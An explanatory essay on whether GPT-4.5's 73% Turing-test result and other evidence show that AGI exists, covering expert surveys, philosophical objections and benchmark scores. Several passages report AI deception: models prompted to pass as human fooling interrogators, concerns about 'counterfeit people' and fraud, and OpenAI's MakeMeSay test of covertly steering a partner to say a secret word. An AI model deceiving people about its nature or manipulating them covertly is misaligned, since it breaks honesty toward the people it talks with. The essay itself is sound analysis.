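Turing set no pass mark or time limit, so his standard is open to interpretation. The 73% is a good score, since it beats both the 50% mark and the men's score in Temtsin and colleagues' version of the original game. The problem is that the conversations were short. In 1952, Turing had in mind a test in which any question was allowed, which is hard to achieve in practice when there is time for only four. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 did well, would have been better evidence, but they appeared three months after the commentary.

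Turing's standard could also be about the range of questions a machine can answer. The interrogators in San Diego rarely asked the kind of questions he imagined. The commentary's evidence of expert-level performance is much closer to what he had in mind, even though it comes from exams and competitions in which no machine was pretending to be human. That evidence is therefore the best case for saying that LLMs meet Turing's standard.

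It is also uncertain what Turing would have concluded. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence "as we think Turing would have done", but Kenny Easwaran, in his comment on Daily Nous, isn't convinced that he would have. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer as one that can do whatever any other computing machine can do, if it receives a description of that machine. Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence. He finds it more natural to read Turing like the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances.

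Like the commentary, Easwaran's reading ties intelligence to what a system does, but it makes the range of circumstances all-important. The test covered one circumstance, a five-minute chat with a stranger, in which GPT-4.5 behaved very suitably.

### The survey of AI researchers

The *Nature* commentary contrasts its conclusion that AGI exists with a survey of experts from March 2025, the month of the Turing-test result. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Four academics published the commentary within a year of the survey.

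Chen and colleagues think the experts' reluctance has three sources. People confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. The subject is emotionally charged because AGI threatens the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent. And companies set standards, such as perfect reliability, that have more to do with profit than with intelligence.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It asked its community about 17 topics, and 475 people responded. About a fifth were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, so the sample includes far more people from universities than from the companies that build the largest models.

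Respondents chose which sets of questions to answer. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the doubtful 76% were roughly 110 to 200 people. A clear majority of those who answered were doubtful, but this is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to choose those questions.

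Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI, but the survey question covered current AI approaches in general. The question was also narrower than whether AGI will arrive, since a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years from a new method, or from an LLM combined with other tools.

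The survey and the commentary don't flatly contradict each other, because the survey asked what scaling would achieve, while the commentary is about what exists, however people built it. The survey also didn't settle on Chen and colleagues' meaning of AGI. Live Science explained the term as systems that learn as effectively as humans or better. The commentary expressly doesn't require this, since LLMs need far more data than a child does.

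Confusion, emotion and commerce may partly account for the 76%, but the respondents also had technical reasons, which a person can hold without being afraid of AI. Among those who gave an estimate, 62% thought that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on embodiment thought it important for the future of AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since GPT-4. He also argued that the networks in use were badly suited to representing concepts.

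Later events have weakened some of these doubts. According to Live Science, respondents saw GPT-5's absence as a sign of stagnation. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and it later did at least as well as people in the 15-minute Turing test. AI models also won Olympiad gold medals that summer. The survey is good evidence of what many researchers expected in early 2025, when they could hardly have known of GPT-4.5's result, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that Chen and colleagues described a year later.

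Researchers were also less united than the figure suggests. Norvig, who co-wrote the 2023 essay announcing that AGI was here, contributed to the AGI chapter of AAAI's report.

### Why the commentary caused a stir

The claim that AGI exists wasn't new in February 2026, but no one had made it so bluntly in such a prominent place. Many scientists treat *Nature* as the world's leading journal. The authors said that the problem of creating AGI had been solved, not just that AGI was near or that LLMs showed early signs of it. They compared the event to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin and wrote that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

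Philosophers were sharply divided over the commentary. The post on Leiter Reports drew 51 responses. In the first, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini said that LLMs had been at human level for more than two years. The next person wrote, "No, of course not. For god's sake." The blog's host then asked for arguments. On Daily Nous, several readers disliked the suggestion in the commentary that the conclusion was straightforward once confusions and biases were cleared away. They thought it insulted everyone who disagreed.

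*Nature* also published replies, including a short one by Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus introduced a longer version of the reply by calling the commentary "perhaps the most recent such claim". He saw it as part of a growing trend. That is probably more accurate than calling it a turning point, because the commentary changed where people made the argument more than it changed the argument itself.

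### How the figure travelled

News coverage of the experiment in 2025 had been fairly careful about AGI. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges* reported that some researchers did not think the result showed AGI. It cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the Turing test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence.

After the commentary, the 73% figure began to appear as part of a case for AGI. In her article for the university, Johnson describes Turing's question of whether a machine could pass as human, then writes, "Seventy-five years later, that future is here." She cites the 73% two paragraphs later, again without mentioning the persona or the time limit, and presents it as something that happened on the same campus while the four authors were talking. When she later describes the three levels, she characterizes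 the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation and doesn't mention GPT-4.5.

Mindplex went further and said that LLMs "effectively cleared" the Turing-test level in 2025, when people judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did actual humans. This treats the 73 percent figure as the evidence for the level, which the commentary's authors don't do in their own description. Mindplex also says they reaffirm the Turing test as the only viable way to evaluate general intelligence, which is close to the opposite of their view that no single test is definitive.

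The behaviour that matters most to the commentary's argument is in the expert level. Readers can easily think the argument rests on the Turing test instead, because the commentary opens with a machine passing one and later says that machines have reached the "Turing-test level". Critics have read it this way too. Patrick Lin, after what he called a quick look, wrote on Daily Nous that the argument seemed to depend crucially on behaviorism and the Turing test. He was right that it depends on inferring intelligence from behaviour.

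Other readers paid little attention to the figure. The Daily Nous post summarises the commentary without mentioning it. Vannacci, who answered the commentary in a letter published in *Nature*, begins a summary of its argument in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* with LLMs solving new mathematical problems.

Later claims that AGI had arrived relied on newer models. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Its review of the evidence began with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let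 it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

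## What passing the test can and cannot show about intelligence

GPT-4.5's 73% result shows that an LLM with a suitable prompt can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat. Whether it also shows intelligence depends on how much anyone can infer from conversation alone, which philosophers were debating long before a machine came close to passing the test.

### Substitution and deception

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They also call it a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people into believing it is human. Neither description depends on a theory of intelligence. GPT-4.5 deceived the interrogator in nearly three-quarters of its games with the persona prompt. But the researchers had told it to pass as human, so the result is not evidence that it would deceive anyone without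 being asked.

A short deception may be easier outside the laboratory. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. Someone who gets a message from a stranger on a dating site usually has no such warning and no real person to compare the stranger with. A fraud that goes on for weeks may be harder, because the victim has many more chances to notice something.

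Jones and Bergen worry about "counterfeit people", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People might spend more and more time with simulated company, and whoever controls the simulations could influence what they think. Imitation conversations might also make real ones less valuable, as counterfeit money debases a currency. The experiment didn't measure any of these effects, but it did show that the imitations are good enough to pass as human in a short conversation.

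The researchers also suggest that such systems could replace parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. The win rate is weaker evidence for this, because it measures how often judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, not how well it solves customers' problems, such as a broken router. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games while playing a teenager who claimed not to know much. It might also do well on a help desk, but researchers would have to test it there to find out.

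### Proof, requirement or evidence

People who think that passing the test has something to do with intelligence could mean any of three things:

- **Proof.** Nothing could pass without being intelligent.
- **Requirement.** Nothing intelligent could fail.
- **Evidence.** A pass makes it more likely that the system is intelligent.

The San Diego results show that intelligence doesn't require passing the Turing test. The human witnesses who played against GPT-4.5 with the persona won 27% of their games, significantly below half. Under the rule that Jones and Bergen applied to machines, these people failed the test, yet nobody concludes that they weren't intelligent. Turing didn't treat passing as a requirement either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is therefore beside the point to object that the test is chauvinistic on the grounds that an intelligent being might be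 unable to converse with us.

A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute the claim that passing the test proves intelligence. To rebut the claim that passing is only evidence of intelligence, a critic has to show that unintelligent systems are fairly likely to pass, not just that one conceivably could. Proudfoot reads Turing as holding that success is sufficient for thinking. The encyclopedia attributes a weaker claim to Turing, that conversation gives us "good grounds" to suppose that something is intelligent. It adds that surviving repeated interrogation by someone who knows a machine is present would be at least a prima facie reason to think the machine intelligent.

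### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People avoid arguing about this endlessly by adopting what he called a polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no reason to exclude a machine that could talk as well as they do.

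If two witnesses give equally good answers, it is reasonable to ask someone who calls only one of them intelligent to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that people have more evidence than conversation when they judge one another. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can think, and other people have brains like ours.

Rapaport, whose essay sorts opinions on whether LLMs have passed, defends a different reading of Turing. On this view, the test replaces the question of what intelligence really is with the question of whether people take a system to be intelligent, so it doesn't detect intelligence. Rapaport compares it to a television cooking competition, where the winner is the chef whose dish the judges liked and there is no independent measure of the best cook. Turing similarly wrote in 1948 that whether we regard a thing as intelligent is determined "as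 much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties.

Even if intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, the 73% result doesn't show that interrogators considered GPT-4.5 intelligent. They were asked to pick the human, not the more intelligent witness, and some picked ELIZA because it seemed rude or confused.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the best-known counterexample to the claim that passing the test proves intelligence. In it, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would talk as cleverly as the people who wrote the lines, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

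Nobody could build such a machine. Even if an interrogator had only a million sensible things to type at each turn, a typical five-minute game in San Diego, with about four messages from the interrogator, would require a table with a million to the fourth power, or 10²⁴, entries. The eleven messages of a typical 15-minute game would require 10⁶⁶ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so it can't contain even the smaller table.

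In a comment on the commentary at Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argues that the size of the table is irrelevant. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, then intelligence can't consist in behaviour, however large the system would have to be. This is a sound objection to treating a pass as proof of intelligence, but it has little force against treating a pass as evidence, because a machine that can't exist can't explain a pass that happened. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

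Chen and colleagues answer both the lookup-table objection and the charge that LLMs only recombine their training text by pointing to new problems that LLMs have solved. This is a good answer, because a solution can't be stored before anyone has found it.

Five minutes of small talk probably doesn't supply problems of this kind. Most of the questions are familiar, even though almost every conversation is a new sequence of words. Millions of people have written about how their day went, what they study and what music they like. A program could answer many such questions without Block's table, using a large stock of familiar replies and some skill at fitting them together. ELIZA won 23% of its games with a tiny stock and almost no skill. Turing's imagined question about whether "a winter's day" would suit Shakespeare's sonnet is much harder to answer with stock replies, because the interrogator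 made it up in response to the previous answer.

Interrogators in San Diego could have asked questions like that but rarely did. The commentary's reply to Block therefore works for its evidence from mathematics but gives little support to the Turing-test result.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is harder to answer by posing new problems. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching and copying the symbols, and he passes out answers that a native speaker would find sensible, but he doesn't understand the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand it either, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

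The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think the man's head would then contain two sets of abilities, one of which he can't access. Philosophers have never settled the dispute.

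Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as one likes, so it might well produce answers to questions nobody had asked before. His argument is about whether following the rules amounts to understanding, and good performance can't decide that. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the commentary never addresses this argument. Critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world, and the commentary replies that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, but the man in the room could answer those questions in Chinese too.

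How much Searle's Chinese room argument weakens the commentary depends on whether general intelligence includes understanding. Chen and colleagues mostly use the term to mean broad and deep ability. The Chinese room has that ability, so someone can agree with Searle and still believe that AGI exists. But his argument does matter when they compare AGI's arrival to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin, because a very able system that understood nothing, though important, would challenge humanity's view of itself much less.

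### Too easy for some machines and too hard for others

Many critics think the test is too easy because people are gullible. Marcus and his co-authors, in their reply to the commentary, argue that systems have "passed" by exploiting superficial cues and judges who aren't experts, citing Eugene Goostman as an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the earlier program PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991 and Cleverbot fooled more than half in 2011, though both trials were very small.

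Rapaport illustrates how much the judge can contribute. A user pretending to be Hamlet was talking with ELIZA, which responded predictably, as usual, until it happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment. The user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The idea about the play was good, but it came from the user, not the program.

Jones and Bergen accept that their results partly confirm the worry about gullible judges. They also used ELIZA to check whether the machines succeeded because judges readily see a person in any chatbot. Both models prompted to adopt a persona did significantly better than ELIZA among the undergraduates and on Prolific, so that readiness can't fully explain their success.

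The opposite complaint is that the test is too hard, because the machine has to deceive and the human only has to be honest. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which an interrogator could identify at once by asking, "Are you a machine?" An LLM without a prompt would give itself away in the same way. Jones and Bergen note that Turing's paper can also be read as describing a game in which the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. Both would then have to deceive, which would remove the unfairness.

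In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) objects to equating the two and argues that the attribution of intelligence should be left to communities. Pantsar also finds the test's status in AI research peculiar, because virtually every textbook presents it as important, yet reports that a program has passed have had relatively little effect.

The complaints that the Turing test is too easy and that it is too hard are compatible, because an unintelligent system can pass by impersonating people well and an intelligent one can fail because it won't pretend to be human. Both kinds of error make the result weaker evidence about intelligence.

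### How far a pass should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to be more exact about this. All the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose someone thinks before the experiment that there is a 20% chance that a certain system has general intelligence. They think it would pass with probability 0.8 if it does and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability that it has general intelligence is

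(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%

Suppose 100 AI systems take the Turing test, and 20 of them have general intelligence. If 16 of those 20 pass, along with 32 of the other 80, then a third of the 48 systems that pass have general intelligence. In this example, passing is evidence of general intelligence because it raises the probability from 20% to 33%, but a system that passes still probably lacks it.

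The outcome depends heavily on how often systems without general intelligence pass the test. In the table, only that rate changes, and the other two numbers stay the same.

| Chance that a system without general intelligence passes | Probability of general intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 91% |

In the top row, intelligent and unintelligent systems pass equally often, and a pass means nothing. In the bottom row it is close to proof. Most of the disagreement about the Turing test can be put as a disagreement about which row is right. (The starting point matters too. Someone who began at 50% would end at 67% with a false-pass chance of 0.4.)

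One reason to prefer the upper rows is that GPT-4.5 failed with one prompt and passed with another. The model was equally intelligent in both sets of games, so the result must depend a good deal on something other than intelligence. Jones and Bergen also chose the persona from several candidates, and trying more prompts raises the chance that even a system without general intelligence will pass with one of them.

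Strictly, the evidence is both GPT-4.5's pass with the persona and its failure without it. One might expect a generally intelligent system that knew it was in a Turing test to work out for itself how to seem human. Suppose such a system would show this pattern of results with probability 0.2, and a system without general intelligence with probability 0.3. A 20% prior probability that GPT-4.5 is generally intelligent would then fall to 14%.

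Those two numbers are easy to dispute. Companies train their models to write like helpful assistants, and the failure may show only how strong that habit is. Plenty of intelligent people also become stilted when told to act naturally. If both kinds of system were equally likely to show the pattern, the probability would stay at 20%. But anyone who updates on the 73% and ignores the 36% is using only the evidence that favours their conclusion.

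### If GPT-4.5, then LLaMa

LLaMa-3.1-405B also passed, winning 56% of its five-minute games with the persona and 56% of its 15-minute games. If GPT-4.5's pass alone shows that AGI has arrived, then LLaMa, which Meta released in July 2024, must also count as AGI.

Kirk-Giannini, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig all think that AI had reached general intelligence before LLaMa-3.1 came out, so they would readily accept the argument's conclusion. But they didn't need a Turing test to reach their view.

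Another response is to require a machine to win significantly more than half its games, which GPT-4.5 did in both groups and LLaMa in only one. But this helps only if a higher win rate indicates greater intelligence, and the 15-minute study suggests that it doesn't. If it did, GPT-5 ought to have clearly outperformed LLaMa-3.1, a much less capable model. With the same persona under the same conditions, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

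The best response is that passing the test was never meant to be enough evidence on its own. GPT-4.5 and its successors might have general intelligence because of everything else they can do, and LLaMa might lack it because it can do less. This is reasonable, and it is close to how Chen and colleagues argue. But it means that only the other evidence distinguishes the AGI from the system that isn't one, since both passed the Turing test.

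LLaMa's pass also affects the table of probabilities. Three models played the persona in the San Diego studies, and all three passed. Anyone who believes that LLaMa lacked general intelligence must count its pass as false, and with one false pass among so few trials, it would be strange to put the chance of a false pass at 0.02. They could keep the number that low only by saying that LLaMa was generally intelligent. A pass is therefore strong evidence of general intelligence mainly for people who already thought that the LLMs of 2024 were AGI.

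### Does it matter how the machine works?

Several replies to the commentary object to treating people and machines alike. Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence makes this objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter that *Nature* published in April. According to the letter, Chen and colleagues treat human minds and LLMs as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, but only the human mind is one. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas the statistical prediction of the next token is already a sufficient explanation of what an LLM does. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

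Vannacci anticipates the reply that nobody can trace how an LLM reaches a particular answer. In a longer account of the letter, he grants that the internal complexity is enormous but denies that this makes the system mysterious, because we know its architecture and what its training optimised. By contrast, Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, said in Johnson's article that researchers had built very capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded, and that there is no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

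Bergen has the stronger argument. "It predicts the next token" describes the task the network was trained on, but not what the network learned to do to succeed at it. For example, being able to follow a correct proof helps in predicting its last line. Similarly, knowing how natural selection works doesn't explain how a particular person plays chess.

Vannacci's standard of proof also has a problem. Rapaport points out that one can say human thinking is "nothing but" the firing of neurons, just as one can say an LLM is nothing but statistical prediction. If neuroscientists one day completed their account of the brain, they would have a sufficient explanation of human behaviour, and by Vannacci's reasoning there would be no grounds left for calling people intelligent. It seems more sensible to say that an explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of intelligence can both be true.

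Turing had noticed the psychology behind Vannacci's objection. In the 1948 passage that Rapaport quotes, he wrote that two people might disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them "would have found out the rules of its behaviour", but he didn't say that this person was right.

Maudlin has a more defensible version of the objection. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If the shopper learned that many people had spent years making things that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough, even though the apple hadn't changed. Maudlin argues that it likewise isn't bias to consider that engineers built an LLM and that it didn't grow up or go to school, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information.

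This fits the Bayesian example, because knowing how a system came about changes the estimate of how often it would pass without being intelligent. Companies trained LLMs on vast amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to sound human whether or not they are intelligent. A human-sounding chat is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Their training explains much less well how they could solve a new mathematical problem, since imitating the style of mathematicians doesn't make a proof correct. Maudlin wouldn't accept this, because he thinks no output is enough without some assurance that the system produced it in a way appropriately similar to ours.

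*The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a reply in Tech Policy Press, takes the fake-apple point further. It accuses the AI industry of turning a philosophical inquiry into a design brief, so that language, once a sign of thought, is now a way "to forge the evidence". That describes the persona prompt quite well, since its only purpose was to make the model pass. The essay blames functionalism, which it takes to be the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were, but that view is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on the role it plays inside a system, so they can deny that Block's lookup table is intelligent even though it behaves perfectly.

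Marcus and his co-authors also object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen. Nobody took this to show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. They also cite an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The LLMs often reached the same ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

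From such cases they conclude that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. That goes too far, because the researchers themselves used behaviour to find the difference between people and LLMs. They gave both harder cases and looked at more than the final answer. This is a good reason to use harder tests than four messages of small talk, but not a reason to stop judging by behaviour.

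### Is there one thing to test for?

Every calculation above assumed that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The blog post *Turing cycles* rejects the question of whether a system has it, because it regards human-level intelligence as many related abilities. It cites twentieth-century intelligence testing, where the temptation to treat intelligence as a single thing led to all sorts of confusion.

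The label also matters, according to the post, because readers who see "AGI" think of C-3PO or Commander Data, even when an author has carefully defined it as something less. The post argues that the term became necessary because companies had begun to call every kind of machine learning "AI". AGI was supposed to mean something beyond ordinary AI, and people often use it interchangeably with superintelligence. Chen and his co-authors distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, and Chen said in Johnson's article that LLMs have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. That clarifies what he means by the term, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that general intelligence itself may not be one thing.

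*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) examines a related assumption, that intelligences can be ranked on a single line, with humans as the main benchmark. GPT-4.5 has no obvious place above or below humans on such a line, because in the San Diego test it was better than people at seeming human when it was given a character to play and worse when it wasn't. If there is no single line, a pass can still raise the probability that a system has certain abilities, such as keeping track of a short conversation or staying in character, but it can't move the system up a general scale.

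A Policy Forum article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests", proposes to stop using imitation as the measure of progress. José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues published it in August 2026. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre to which one of them belongs, they think that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a benchmark years ago but that its focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes talk of AGI. They want evaluators to ask about three other things:

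- **Diversity:** whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.
- **Partnership:** whether working with it makes people more capable over time, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- **Systemicity:** whether using it is good for society as a whole, beyond its benefit to one user.

King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight*, a write-up of a 2025 conference, similarly reports a consensus that Turing's test isn't dead but has become "a limiting metaphor". It calls for testing how systems learn, reason and affect people, not only whether they can convince.

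These proposals don't refute the claim that AGI exists. Someone could accept all three of the *Science* article's criteria and still want to know whether a machine has general intelligence, just as one can ask both how clever a colleague is and whether she is good for the team. But under the partnership and systemicity criteria, GPT-4.5's ability to pass as a human stranger could well count against it, since most people talking to a machine would want to know that they are.

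## What GPT-4.5 could and could not do when it passed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, about a month before Jones and Bergen reported its Turing-test result. It was OpenAI's largest model and its best for conversation, but a smaller OpenAI model was far better at competition mathematics. The 73% win rate could show that AGI had arrived only if GPT-4.5 itself was an AGI, so its other scores from early 2025 are relevant.

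### A model for conversation

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), describes two ways to improve an LLM. The first is to train a larger network on more data, which gives the model broader knowledge and better intuition. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 this way. The second is to train a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics, science and logic. OpenAI used this method for its "reasoning models" o1 and o3-mini.

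Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4.5 the first model that "feels like talking to a thoughtful person", Quartz reported. He also warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The launch post gives an example of what Altman meant. When a user says they are having a tough time after failing a test, GPT-4.5 offers a few words of sympathy and asks whether they want to talk or would prefer a distraction, while another model replies with a numbered list of six suggestions. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category. This manner must have helped in the Turing test, though it wasn't enough for GPT-4.5 to pass without the persona.

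One of OpenAI's safety tests called for similar skills. In MakeMeSay, a model receives a secret word, such as "crate", and tries to get its partner to say it without the partner guessing that it is the secret word. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, the highest rate of the models tested, according to its system card, a report on the model's safety and abilities (OpenAI, 2025). Deep research, an OpenAI agent that was much better than GPT-4.5 at most technical tasks, succeeded 24% of the time. The partner was GPT-4o playing a human, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-4.5 would manipulate people. But it suggests that, among models of that time, being better at solving problems didn't necessarily mean being better at steering a conversation.

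### Mathematics, science and programming

The launch post compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini at its "high" setting, which allows more reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
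| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

The AIME is a 15-question exam for American school students who have done well in an earlier contest. GPT-4.5's score is equivalent to five or six correct answers, and o3-mini's to about 13. Most adults would get few or none right, so GPT-4.5 was good at mathematics by ordinary standards, but well behind the best AI of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1, o3-mini and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

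GPT-4.5 did better on tasks that depended more on knowledge than calculation. It correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 15% for o3-mini.

GPT-4.5 also beat o3-mini at the freelance jobs, which are real software tasks priced at what clients paid. It earned $186,125 of a possible $500,800, mostly by choosing the best of several proposals written by other people, where it was right 44% of the time. It succeeded in 20% of the tasks where it had to write the code itself.

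In the system card, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and said that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests of dangerous capabilities. With 12 attempts at each computer-security challenge, it solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI cautions that such results are lower bounds, since better prompts or tools might raise the scores. Prompting made a large difference in the Turing test, but nobody has shown that a prompt could have closed a 50-point gap in mathematics.

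### Unfamiliar puzzles

School exams and science questions resemble material an LLM has seen in training. The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to avoid this. Each one shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People and machines get two attempts at each puzzle.

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, published these scores on 24 March 2025, when it introduced a harder second version. It labelled some of the scores as estimates, and these are preceded by "about" here.

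| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | about 4% |
| o1-pro | about 50% | about 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 35% | 0.0% |
| R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored zero on the second version, but this is weak evidence against it because the reasoning models did hardly any better. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on the test, says that scores below 5% are generally not meaningful. The first version is more informative. On that version, GPT-4.5 solved about a tenth of the puzzles, o3-mini solved a third, and an early version of o3 beat the average person.

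The commentary's case depends heavily on LLMs' success with new problems, but GPT-4.5 did poorly on these puzzles, which ordinary people can often solve without special knowledge. This makes it harder to use GPT-4.5 as an example of general intelligence. However, the puzzles are only one kind of new problem, and they suit people, who can see the patterns at a glance.

The gap between people and machines on these puzzles didn't last. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on the second version, according to ARC Prize. The Decoder reported that a system the company Poetiq built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 75%, above the human average. One observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to these puzzles and might not carry over to real problems.

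### Longer tasks

GPT-4.5 did well at short, self-contained technical questions. It scored about 80% on both the coding and multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers. OpenAI warns against reading much into this, because an interview tests an hour's work and a real research project takes from a month to more than a year.

GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research scored 78% on a set of tasks that required many steps at a computer, such as setting up a server to run another AI model. But in a test based on data-science competitions, GPT-4.5, deep research, o1 and o3-mini each won at least a bronze medal in 11% of the contests.

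METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for a week before its release. It measured a time horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR ran the model with software designed for o1, so a better set-up might have raised the figure somewhat.

GPT-4.5's time horizon of 30 minutes was much longer than GPT-4's, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives as 4 minutes. It was about half the 59 minutes reached by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's March 2025 paper.

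Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unreliable on hour-long tasks, however. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that it had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Its odds of success fell from four to one at 15 minutes to even at about an hour, roughly halving each time the task length doubled. If GPT-4.5 followed the same pattern, it would have had an 80% chance of success on tasks of seven or eight minutes and only a 20% chance on two-hour tasks.

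A five-minute Turing test could hardly reveal this weakness. The interrogator set no long task, so GPT-4.5 never had to notice and fix an error it had made an hour earlier.

### One model's conversation, other models' mathematics

The *Nature* commentary attributes to "current LLMs" both GPT-4.5's conversation and the olympiad gold medals of newer models. GPT-4.5 itself was nowhere near a gold medal. It got five or six of the 15 answers right on the AIME, and American students who do well on that exam must still get through a national olympiad, where they write full proofs, before they can compete for a place on the international team.

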